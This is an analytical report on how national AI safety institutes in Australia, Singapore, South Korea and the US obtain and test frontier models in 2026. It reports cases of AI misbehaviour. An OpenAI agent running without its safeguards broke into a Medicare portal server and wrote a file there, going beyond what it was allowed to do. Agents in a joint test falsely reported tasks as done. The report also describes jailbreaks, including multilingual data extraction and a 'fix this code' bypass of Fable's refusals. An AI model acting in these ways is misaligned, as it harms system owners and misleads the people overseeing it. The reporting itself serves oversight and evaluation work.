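The Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on 1 April 2026, two months before the country's AI Safety Institute opened. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Dario Amodei signed it. The parties intend to cooperate through "technical exchanges and collaborations with safety and security institutions", which include the institute, so that both sides understand new capabilities and risks.

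Anthropic called its commitment to the institute "central" to the memorandum and said that it would take part in "joint safety and security evaluations". The published text does not provide for any evaluations. The parties left room for separate arrangements, which could cover the evaluations Anthropic has in mind, much as Britain gets its access through unpublished agreements. Nothing obliges Anthropic to make such an arrangement, and the parties state that they do not intend the memorandum to have legal effect.

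The memorandum also covers helping the Australian public service adopt AI, including "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values". This part relates most directly to the models that Australian officials would use, but the parties assign nobody to check it.

Microsoft signed three weeks later, on terms that give the institute more to do. In the text that the Australian Government published, Microsoft commits to technical exchanges and collaborative research with the institute, including on ways to evaluate high-risk capabilities. It also intends to work with the institute on the problem of people relying too heavily on companion chatbots or becoming emotionally dependent on them. For that work, information from the company could be almost as useful as the model, because the evidence lies in how people behave over months, which the company can observe and an outside tester can't. Microsoft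 does not commit to sharing that evidence, though.

| | Japan and Anthropic, October 2025 (official summary) | Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Australia and Microsoft, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the institute? | Yes, as a party | Yes, as one example | Yes |
| Does it promise the model or only information? | Information about companies' methods | Information only | Information and joint research |
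| Does access come before release? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Is the version tested the version the country uses? | Not mentioned | Not addressed | Not addressed |

OpenAI has also made agreements in Australia with other kinds of partner. Under its OpenAI for Australia programme, it signed a memorandum with NEXTDC, a data-centre company, to develop what the companies call sovereign AI infrastructure at a site in Sydney, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI announces raft of partnerships with Australian companies*. The premier of South Australia signed another at OpenAI's headquarters, according to Godde's *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer*. A federal testing body has no obvious role in an agreement between two companies, and it would probably need an invitation to take part in a state's agreement.

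### What the Australian institute has tested

Australia's AI Safety Institute began operating on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. In his July speech *AI Safety Forum*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said that in its first month the institute was "already testing frontier AI models with technical partners". The government repeated on 21 July that testing had begun, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026).

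Neither statement identifies a model, a vendor or a kind of access. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, and the national science agency CSIRO as technical partners. The institute could run tests with these partners without involving a vendor, since anyone can open a customer account. Charlton said that the work was under way "while models are still in the lab". Taken literally, this would mean access before release, but the closing lines of a speech are weak evidence of it.

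The institute's budget of A$29.9 million over four years limits what it can do with any access it gets. IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* considers this far too little for the range of work the government expects. UK AISI had £100 million for two years. The Australian team includes people who have worked at UK AISI and Google DeepMind, so it may run short of computing power before it runs short of expertise.

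### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Seventeen days after the institute opened, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

OpenAI had given the agent a task about medical spending and was running it without the usual safeguards of its public models. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands, without a password, on the server of a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence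 that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Agency staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

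At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and its handling of them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It promised a task force with independent Australian members and support for the country's cyber defences, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. Neither commitment would give the Australian institute a model to test.

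Asking the four questions would not have prevented this, because they concern models that a vendor supplies to a country. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the model behind this agent was unreleased. The harm happened while OpenAI was still training and evaluating its models, before even the best pre-deployment access normally starts.

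An outside tester would also have struggled to find the breach afterwards. The week before the hearing, OpenAI said that it was searching about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, which cost more than US$500,000 a day. At that rate, the search would use up the Australian institute's four-year budget in about six weeks. Only the developer can do that work, so Australia needed to require OpenAI to report what it found, but it had no such requirement.

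### Australia's planned powers

On 10 November the government proposed requiring companies that develop the most advanced models and want to operate in Australia to allow independent evaluation of those models and report incidents rapidly. The institute would carry out the evaluations, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

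This would replace a vendor's consent with a condition of doing business. Araujo and colleagues thought a government has that kind of leverage only over companies it can regulate. The extent of Australia's leverage is uncertain, since a company could sell there later or withhold its newest model. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the government has not set a start date or a threshold for which models the rules cover. The government has also not published the full review of the Medicare incident, although it released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them.

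The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people able to do the testing. Finding them looks like the harder problem if the law passes, because a right to test Astra with its safeguards off is of little use to an institute that can't contain it. Even UK AISI, which has many more staff, let agents reach real people that July.

### Singapore's tests of languages and applications

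Singapore has published more about how AI behaves in Asian languages than about any vendor's unreleased model. Its technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran the first of two public exercises with the non-profit Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024. More than 350 people in nine countries looked for biased stereotypes in four models, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

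IMDA lists the models as Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which the national programme AI Singapore develops. All but Claude are open-weight. SEA-LION's version label shows that AI Singapore built it on the open weights of a foreign vendor's model, Google's Gemma 2, so testing this national model required no permission from abroad.

Of the biased answers testers recorded, 86.1% took a single prompt to elicit and nearly 70% were in regional languages, according to Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages*. The second figure is a share of the biased answers found, not a failure rate, so it would be high if testers worked mostly in their own languages, even if the models were equally biased in English.

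In its second exercise, in January 2026, IMDA moved from testing models to testing applications. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a contest in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps, through seven challenges in English and regional languages. Simple requests often defeated weakly protected apps, and a request that failed once could succeed the next time.

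Protection can vary greatly by language. In one comparison, a participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract data from an app in English, but got the same data immediately by asking one simple question in Khmer. IMDA chose this single case as an illustration, and if the participant attacked in English first, the practice would have helped with the Khmer attempt.

IMDA attributes the leaks to languages for which the developers had not tuned the apps, but GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the apps had been trained for the regional languages. If GovInsider's report is right, a vendor's tuning might not be enough to protect a ministry that buys a localised model.

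GovInsider also describes a test of a real product. The technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, entered an internal staff-benefits chatbot in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a testing scheme for AI applications. Testers tried it in Thai, Thai in Roman letters, English, and a mixture of Thai and English. When asked in Thai about the stock exchange, the chatbot named particular shares in a way that could pass for investment advice. The bank had expected a routine check. The invented housing chatbot might have the same kind of fault, but this one was found only because the bank volunteered its own system for testing.

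Google and AI Singapore supported the 2026 challenge as model developers. It is unclear whether Singapore has an agreement that lets its institute test a vendor's model before release, or test the models its ministries use.

### India's institute

India's technology ministry announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub linked to companies and research bodies around the country. It advertised for a director in May 2026. That autumn, the policy researcher Rudra Chaudhuri wrote in the Hindustan Times that no Indian body was dedicated to testing the models, foreign or domestic, released to Indian users. He said officials and executives constantly asked whether models worked in Indian languages and were safe by Indian standards, but the usefulness of the benchmarks under development would depend on having an institution able to run them.

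He was arguing for faster action, so he had reason to stress the gap. India does have people who can do such work, since the Indian Institute of Technology Madras was a partner in Singapore's 2026 challenge. It seems to lack a body with the standing to ask OpenAI or Google for a model on the government's behalf. India is also outside the international network, so it does not take part in the joint exercises through which smaller institutes gain experience.

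### What the network's joint exercises measure

The network of institutes has run several joint exercises. Its 2024 pilot used an open-weight model, so every institute could run an identical copy. A later exercise examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. The third, described in the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

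Singapore, Japan and the UK led both of the later exercises. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian accounts. Neither list of participants includes the United States, a member whose institute has some of the deepest access to commercial models.

The purpose was largely to learn how to test. According to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, the language exercise also tried to make results more consistent and trustworthy between countries. Such an exercise can expose a weakness in one model, but its more lasting benefit is that staff in Nairobi or Canberra have run the same test as staff in London and can compare what they learned.

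The Singaporean and South Korean institutes jointly tested agents on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and office work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle the data involved. A ministry that checked only whether an agent had opened a tenant's claim would not notice if the agent had also sent the tenant's details to the wrong place.

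In July 2026 members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It is for outside testers who run existing tests and grade the answers with software, often another language model. It recommends that testers first define exactly what they want to measure, then check that a public benchmark measures it, that the best models have not already reached its maximum score, and that its questions have not leaked into training data. Testers should score every model by the same criteria, but they may need to prompt each one differently to find the most it can do, because a poor result from a badly suited prompt is weak evidence of a model's ability.

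Another recommendation is that testers compare the automatic grader's marks with human judgements on a sample of answers. This matters especially for a country with its own language. If the app gives a harmful answer because it handles Khmer poorly, a grader with the same weakness could pass it.

The guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, measurements of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results. Most of the problems in the cases above fall in these areas. Members intend to turn to agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

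### Whether shared results can replace access

It makes sense for institutes to share results from tests of dangerous capabilities. A model that can take over a simulated company network in London can do the same in Sydney. A small institute that repeated UK AISI's test through a customer account would spend scarce money on a less informative result. The UK institute's account of the Seoul meeting summarises supporting advice from France's institute that testers with limited resources should begin by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

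The agreements between institutes are vague about what they will send each other. Australia and the UK signed a memorandum in May 2026 to share information on emerging capabilities and risks, exchange best practice for testing, and do joint research, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). That could include unpublished results on a new model, but doesn't have to. Australia has a similar agreement with Canada. The companies' terms may also stop UK AISI from passing on what it learns before a release. Australian officials may know whether they do, but the public doesn't because the government has not published the terms.

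Canada's institute favours openness about a test's aim and method in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, but would withhold details that could help an attacker, such as successful jailbreaks and datasets on weapons. This is sensible for publication, but it could be the wrong rule for sharing between governments, because another country's ministry running the same model would need those details to protect itself.

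The Australian parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recommended evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers, and suggested that companies training models abroad could meet this requirement through the network, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Each country would then not have to send its own testers to California. But most institutes in the network have no power to demand access to models, so an Australian legal duty might depend on a voluntary arrangement between a company and a foreign government.

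Shared results also leave out what differs between countries. UK AISI has no reason to test a Thai benefits chatbot in Romanised Thai or to compare an Estonian version of ChatGPT with the global one. For these tests, an institute mostly needs the cooperation of its own ministries, which is easier to get than access to a vendor's unreleased model. A small institute would do well to spend its money on these tests and leave the cyber ranges to UK AISI.

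Even then, it would depend on Britain for warnings about the most dangerous models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI's early access has been under threat. If Britain lost that access, every government relying on its results would lose them too.

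## South Korea's institute and its tests after release, 2025 to 2026

South Korea is better placed to test models than most governments that rely on Britain's results. Its AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry has cooperation agreements with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and it runs a competition among Korean companies to build domestic models. But the ministry confirmed in August 2026 that the institute had never tested a model before its release.

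### What the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic cover

The ministry signed a memorandum with OpenAI in October 2025. According to DigitalToday, that memorandum created a general framework for cooperation on AI, which the institute's own memorandum with OpenAI extended to safety eight months later. Korea's testers had no public role in the partnership during those eight months.

In late May 2026 Korea joined an OpenAI programme that gives selected governments the company's latest models for cyber defence. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC* reports that the Korea Internet & Security Agency, not the safety institute, would run Korea's part in it. The institute, which is responsible for testing models, had no working relationship with OpenAI. The ministry had only recently asked the company to start working with the institute on safety assessments,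 and OpenAI had agreed to consider it.

The ministry tried a similar route with Anthropic. At a meeting on 11 May, officials asked the company for information that would help Korea fix security weaknesses before attackers using Mythos could exploit them. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, attended. Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* reported that the ministry was also considering joining Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave chosen organisations access to Mythos, and wanted the institute to lead the effort. At the end of May, none of Glasswing's 52 members was Korean, and in June a US export control restricted foreign access to the Mythos models.

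Two memoranda followed on consecutive days in mid-June, the 16th and 17th according to DigitalToday, or a day later according to other Korean coverage. The first, with OpenAI, made Korea's institute the fourth national institute to sign with the company, after those of the United States, Britain and Japan. The institute and OpenAI agreed to share methods and benchmarks for evaluating models in high-risk fields, and to exchange technical information for an evaluation system that reflects the Korean language and society. 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, adds that they plan to use the institute's Korean benchmark data in joint tests of safety and of how often models make things up. They left the tasks and timetable to later talks.

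The second memorandum is between the ministry and Anthropic. It covers the safety and misuse of models in Korean, adversarial testing of autonomous agents, and sharing information on cyber threats, including weaknesses in the financial sector. The institute is to work with Anthropic on the evaluations. Anthropic also announced that up to 60 researchers at a university consortium would get access to Claude for work on safety and evaluation, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity*. This access could produce useful research, although Claude was already on sale.

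None of the announcements mentions access to models before release, though OpenAI had already agreed to such access in its 2024 memorandum with the American institute. Korea may have asked for the same term and failed to get it, or the later talks may have been meant to settle it. Joint tests in Korean would be valuable either way, and the institute can run them on a publicly available model.

### The August figures and the law behind them

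The ministry told Money Today on 6 August that the institute had evaluated 42 domestic and foreign models, none of them before release. Korea had no legal or institutional channel for the government to receive a model early. The ministry did not answer when asked whether it would create one.

The figure of 42 was probably out of date by then. It matches a list the institute published in May of its tests from January 2025 to April 2026. Over those 16 months the institute tested between two and three models a month, about twice the rate of Britain's institute in its first year. This is an advantage of testing after release, because nobody has to negotiate for each model. But the list gives little more than the names of the models and the kinds of test, so it doesn't show how much work went into testing each model.

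The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, did not create the missing channel. Article 12 allows the science minister to operate the institute and gives the institute six tasks, listed in a slide presentation (Korea AISI, 2025). Most are research on risks, policy, evaluation methods and standards, and the others are international cooperation and helping to make AI systems safe under Article 32.

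Article 32, as the National Assembly passed it in December 2024, sets out the duties of companies that develop systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The government therefore gets the company's account of its own safety work, and neither article requires the company to let the institute check that account against the model. *AI 속도전, 이제는 검증 경쟁이다* (민, 2026), a newspaper column from September 2026, listed how far companies must open their models to outside bodies among the questions Korea had not yet settled.

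### What changed after August

On 28 September, the institute signed its first known agreement to test models before release, with Kakao, a Korean internet company. Kakao will supply its models, agents and the testing infrastructure, and the institute will do the evaluations, according to 심 in *카카오, 인공지능안전연구소와 AI 안전성 평가 체계 구축*. They will start by testing language models before and after deployment, then move on to agents and to models that handle images or sound as well as text.

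| | Institute and OpenAI, June 2026 | Ministry and Anthropic, June 2026 | Institute and Kakao, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the institute? | Yes, as a party | Yes, for the evaluations | Yes, as a party |
| Does it promise the model or only information? | Information and joint tests | Joint tests; access not described | The models and agents |
| Does access come before release? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, and afterwards |
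| Is the version tested the version the country uses? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Kakao's consent is easier to get than OpenAI's because Kakao is a domestic company that has wanted to show its models are safe, and because it and the institute will agree on how much of the results to publish.

Little had changed with foreign developers by 19 November. In an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, the institute's director said he had yet to solve the problem of access to models. He said companies don't give testers access just because they want it, and Korea would have to obtain it through diplomacy and institutions as well as by getting better at testing. He also stressed that the institute supplies evidence for companies and the government to use as they decide, and does not approve or stop releases.

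Korea may have more commercial leverage than this suggests. Anthropic says the country is among the top dozen for use of Claude, and Samsung and LG are introducing it across large parts of their businesses. If the government made early access a condition of selling in Korea, vendors would find that harder to ignore than a request from the institute, but Korea would run the same risk of delayed releases as Australia.

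### The published test of Kakao's Kanana

On 29 December 2025 the ministry published its first safety evaluation of a Korean model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. The institute carried it out with the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body, using tools developed in Korea. Kanana scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's 0.3 model on various safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025).

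The comparison was easy for Kanana because both foreign models were well over a year old, and Meta and Mistral had not built them mainly for Korean users. If the tests were largely in Korean, Kanana would also have had an advantage that might not carry over to other languages. The result is good evidence that Kakao had done some safety work, but it does not show how Kanana compared with the models Koreans were choosing between in December 2025.

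The coverage is unclear about what the testers examined. MLex calls the model multimodal, or able to handle more than text, while 심 identifies it as the language model Kanana-1.5-9.8B. The difference matters because a harmful request hidden in a picture may get past safeguards that would stop the same request in writing.

It is also unclear which risks the test covered. The previous month, TTA, Kakao and the university KAIST had completed AssurAI, a Korean-language safety benchmark with 9,560 items in 35 risk categories. If the evaluation used AssurAI, the developer had helped to write the benchmark. Kakao did use it later to test its own Kanana-2 models (정, *카카오 경량 언어모델 '카나나-2', 글로벌 모델 안전성 앞섰다*). It grouped the categories under five headings, including violence, crime and child protection, and had another AI model grade the answers. Kakao's smallest model scored 0.70, against 0.68 for Google's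 Gemma and 0.58 for Alibaba's Qwen. A different grader might have reversed the small lead over Gemma.

### Whether Korea leads in publishing results

The ministry defended its record in August by saying that few governments had evaluated a commercial model and published the result. It counted only two such evaluations by Britain, both with the United States, and none by Japan, Singapore, the European Union, Canada, France or Australia. Korea had published its evaluation of Kanana.

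The British count would have been right in early 2025, when UK AISI's website listed two joint evaluations, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. By August 2026 it was badly out of date. In April and May alone, UK AISI had published detailed results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, including the number of attempts and successes on each cyber range. Singapore had also published findings from tests of four named commercial and national models, although it tested only for biased stereotypes.

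Out of 42 evaluations, Korea had published one general safety report on a commercial product after its launch, a favourable report on a domestic company's model, Kanana. The ministry could argue that it meant only this kind of report, and by that definition Kanana may well be unusual. As of June, the public had no detailed results for any foreign model on the list.

이 reports that some in the industry suspect the institute kept quiet because its results would have revealed the gap between the big American models and those of the state-backed Korean project. The institute has since become more open. On 15 June it published a report, with figures, on its joint test of agents with Singapore's institute. The two institutes tested for five kinds of data leak, such as those caused by an agent failing to recognise that a password is sensitive or that a recipient works outside the organisation. Some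 agents also reported that a task was finished when they had not used the tools it required. This fault is especially awkward for an office, because the record would show a completed job.

The report calls the models A, B and C, so a ministry choosing between Claude and ChatGPT would learn from it that agents need watching, but not which agent needs it more. Kim said that from then on the institute would publish as much as possible unless the company refused, and that some names might stay hidden at a company's request, which a vendor with a bad result has the strongest reason to make.

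### The institute's part in the national model project

The gap between Korean and American models is sensitive because the government has committed a lot to closing it. In June 2025 the ministry launched a competition to build a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt, with about 95% of the performance of the world's best. It chose five teams and lets those still competing use government-owned processors. After the second round, in August 2026, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remained. The ministry eliminated the start-up Motif Technologies despite its strong results on global benchmarks, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026).

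Kim says the institute carried out the project's safety evaluations. It is unclear what the results were, whether a poor result could have eliminated a team, or how the evaluations fit with the ministry's statement that no model had been tested before release. The teams may have published their models before the institute tested them, or the ministry may have been counting only early tests of hacking ability, which Money Today had asked about.

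The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has said the national AI model project's evaluation system is "lagging behind global standards", according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). The ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027. It has also proposed a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) programme to build frontier models, because progress abroad has made the original target much harder to reach.

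The ministry is in a similar position to Britain's DSIT, but has more at stake. It pays for the national models, picks the winners, signs the agreements with their foreign rivals and oversees the institute that tests both. An unflattering result for either the national or the foreign models could embarrass it. Publishing the safety scores of the three remaining teams, in the same form as those of the foreign models, would be an easy way to address suspicions of bias.

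The government also planned to offer the national models to the public through AI for Everyone, a free service that was due to start on 15 December 2026, built by consortia under SK Telecom, Kakao and KT. ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* reports that at least half of each consortium's use must come from Korean foundation models and at least another 30% from models by other Korean companies, which leaves no more than a fifth for foreign ones. The government claimed the service reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign products. On an independent index of model ability, the main Korean models scored between 8 and 14 in early December, while the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 66. Both figures could be right, since a service that mostly answers everyday questions doesn't need the best model, but the government had not published the comparison behind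 its claim.

The institute should have far less trouble getting access here, because the developers are Korean, the state is paying, and Kakao has already agreed to testing before deployment. It is unclear whether the institute has tested the service. If it has not, a foreign company's refusal is unlikely to be the reason.

### Testing a model the government already uses

The institute's best opportunity to test an imported model often comes after the vendor releases it and before a public body starts using it, a gap that may last months. Kim says the institute took part in an evaluation before the National Assembly began using an AI system, the kind of test that the housing ministry in the invented example never commissioned. He did not say whose model the system used or what the evaluators found. Such a test can still lead the customer to buy something else or leave out a risky function.

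A test can still change how officials use a service once it is running. Kim wants people to approve any action that is hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money, and a second AI system to monitor what an agent does. A ministry can adopt both measures without asking OpenAI or Anthropic. Kim also says a model's safety results can vary by language, and a ministry can act on those differences too. The Korean institute's tests are most useful here, and they usually need only ordinary customer access.

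Acting on a bad result gets harder with time, as staff come to rely on the system and other software depends on it. The ministry that would have to withdraw the system may also be the one that announced it. The institute would also have to keep a standard set of Korean questions and run them again whenever the vendor replaces the model. This takes little work for a chatbot but more for an agent, because testers have to watch it complete long tasks many times. Kim has asked the government for a testing facility cut off from outside networks, which Korean companies could share. After the British runs of July 2026, building it before asking any vendor for a model with its safeguards off looks sensible.

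If Korea tested a new model only after release, it would learn too late what the model can do for an attacker. Hackers can use a model against Korean hospitals and banks whether or not any ministry has bought it. Korea had this problem with Mythos in May, when the ministry had no findings of its own and had to ask Anthropic for information. The Korea Internet & Security Agency's access to OpenAI's models may help with the next new model, if OpenAI's terms allow the agency to share what it learns with the institute.

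Because some of the harm will not come through a Korean service, Kim has proposed a reporting procedure for accidents abroad that affect Korean users, so that the government can obtain relevant information and investigate. Australia had no such procedure when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. Kim also wants companies to log the instructions an agent received and the steps it took, because without these logs nobody can tell whether the instruction or the model's decision was at fault.

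## How the US government limited foreign testing, April to October 2026

Other governments could rely on British test results only while American companies kept sending Britain their models. In April 2026, the companies still decided whether to do so. By September, the White House was reportedly asking them to delay sending Britain their models, and in October, after British lobbying, it reportedly dropped the request.

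### Who could test Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but kept it off general sale because of its hacking ability. The company said Mythos could find weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model to a limited number of users, including UK AISI, according to *Cyber Security*, a briefing by the law firm Wiggin. Others got access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to repair the faults Mythos found in widely used software. Members included JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft, as Ball notes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*.

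UK AISI's results made Britain a useful ally. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that later that month Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, and proposed cooperating on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She could offer them British expertise but not Mythos Preview, because Anthropic chose who received it. It is unclear whether any other foreign government tested the model that spring. South Korea, for example, had no findings of its own.

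American officials had closer access to Mythos. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* reports that the National Security Agency was already using the model by early May. It also credits Mythos with moving the administration, which had spent a year removing AI rules, towards reviewing new models before release.

### The American plans for review

In early May, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All of these agreements were voluntary, but Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the White House was weighing an executive order to give the federal government a formal role in vetting every new model before release.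 Company executives and officials would design the process together.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office responsible for cybersecurity policy, briefed companies on the order. Under the plan, intelligence and other agencies would review advanced models before release, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*. The office later asked companies to hold models back from Britain.

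Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that a company whose model failed a safety review should lose its eligibility for government contracts. The rule would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train such models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

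Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed a licensing body but also doubted that leaving the companies alone would work. He argued that the risks of general-purpose AI are too varied for one agency to judge, and that a licensing power would attract political pressure from the industry and its opponents. The dispute was mainly about how much power American agencies should have over American companies. The question of when an ally's testers should receive a model came up later, and officials seem to have settled it without a public debate.

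### The export control order of June

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two share a base model, but Anthropic trained Fable, the version for general sale, to refuse offensive hacking requests and put a filter in front of it. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. A member of the House of Lords said the company had less than 90 minutes to act, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief.

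As worded, the order would also have barred most of UK AISI's staff. A minister told the Lords four days later that the institute had already tested both models before their release, so customers lost more immediately than the institute did. A longer ban would have hurt the testers too, because they need to keep testing a model as the developer changes it. It would also have disrupted safety work inside Anthropic. Ball estimates that up to half of the research staff at the leading AI companies are foreign nationals.

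The order followed a paper by outside researchers. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the paper, said the researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws, which Fable refused to review for security problems. When asked to "fix this code", the models repaired it, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn the repairs into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the models worse at repairing software. In a statement reported by ITPro, Anthropic called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak, not a universal one.

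iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* includes Moussouris's account and describes an open letter against the order signed by 42 security executives and researchers. The signatories did not deny that Mythos could write working attacks, but said other models, including the Chinese Kimi 2.7, had comparable abilities. They called the order "unilateral disarmament" of Western defenders. Many of them use such models in their work, so they had an interest in opposing the order, but they were also well placed to compare the tools.

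One peer defended the Americans, saying he understood that they had acted urgently on a security flaw with the law available to them. He pointed out that American companies had lost the models too. His account plausibly explains why the order singled out foreigners. Export law controls foreign access, and officials who wanted a model off the market in an evening may have used it because it was the fastest tool they had. But the effect on a British hospital or a Korean bank was the same whatever the motive.

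Another peer said that UK AISI had found ways around both models' safeguards before launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models but did not address the rest of the claim. If the peer was right, British testers knew of serious weaknesses before the release and had no power to delay it, while the US government could withdraw the models within hours.

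The controls ended later that summer, after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access to new models, according to ITPro. Britain still had access in late July, when UK AISI was running Mythos 5 with the filters off.

### From an order to requests

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reported that OpenAI agreed and that both sides considered the model roughly equal to Mythos. Axios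 and Gold each relied on a single unnamed source, but OpenAI executives then discussed the staggered release at a press briefing.

President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month creating a "voluntary process" for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order said this would not become a licensing regime. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that the executives said the process did not yet exist, which left companies with requests that did not seem very voluntary.

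The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI now also needed government approval for the partners in their trusted-customer programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary. An official said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense, since a company can be legally free to refuse and still expect trouble if it does.

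In early August, officials met technology executives to finalise a security review of new models. The review would cover only closed models, and it was unclear when the White House would publish the details, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

If American reviewers used the full 30-day period and allies had to wait for them to finish, Britain would get the model at about the same time as the public. UK AISI's deepest tests take several weeks, so a rule that merely gave American reviewers access first could delay British testing until after release, even if nobody refused Britain a model.

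### Mythos 5.1 and the institute's letter

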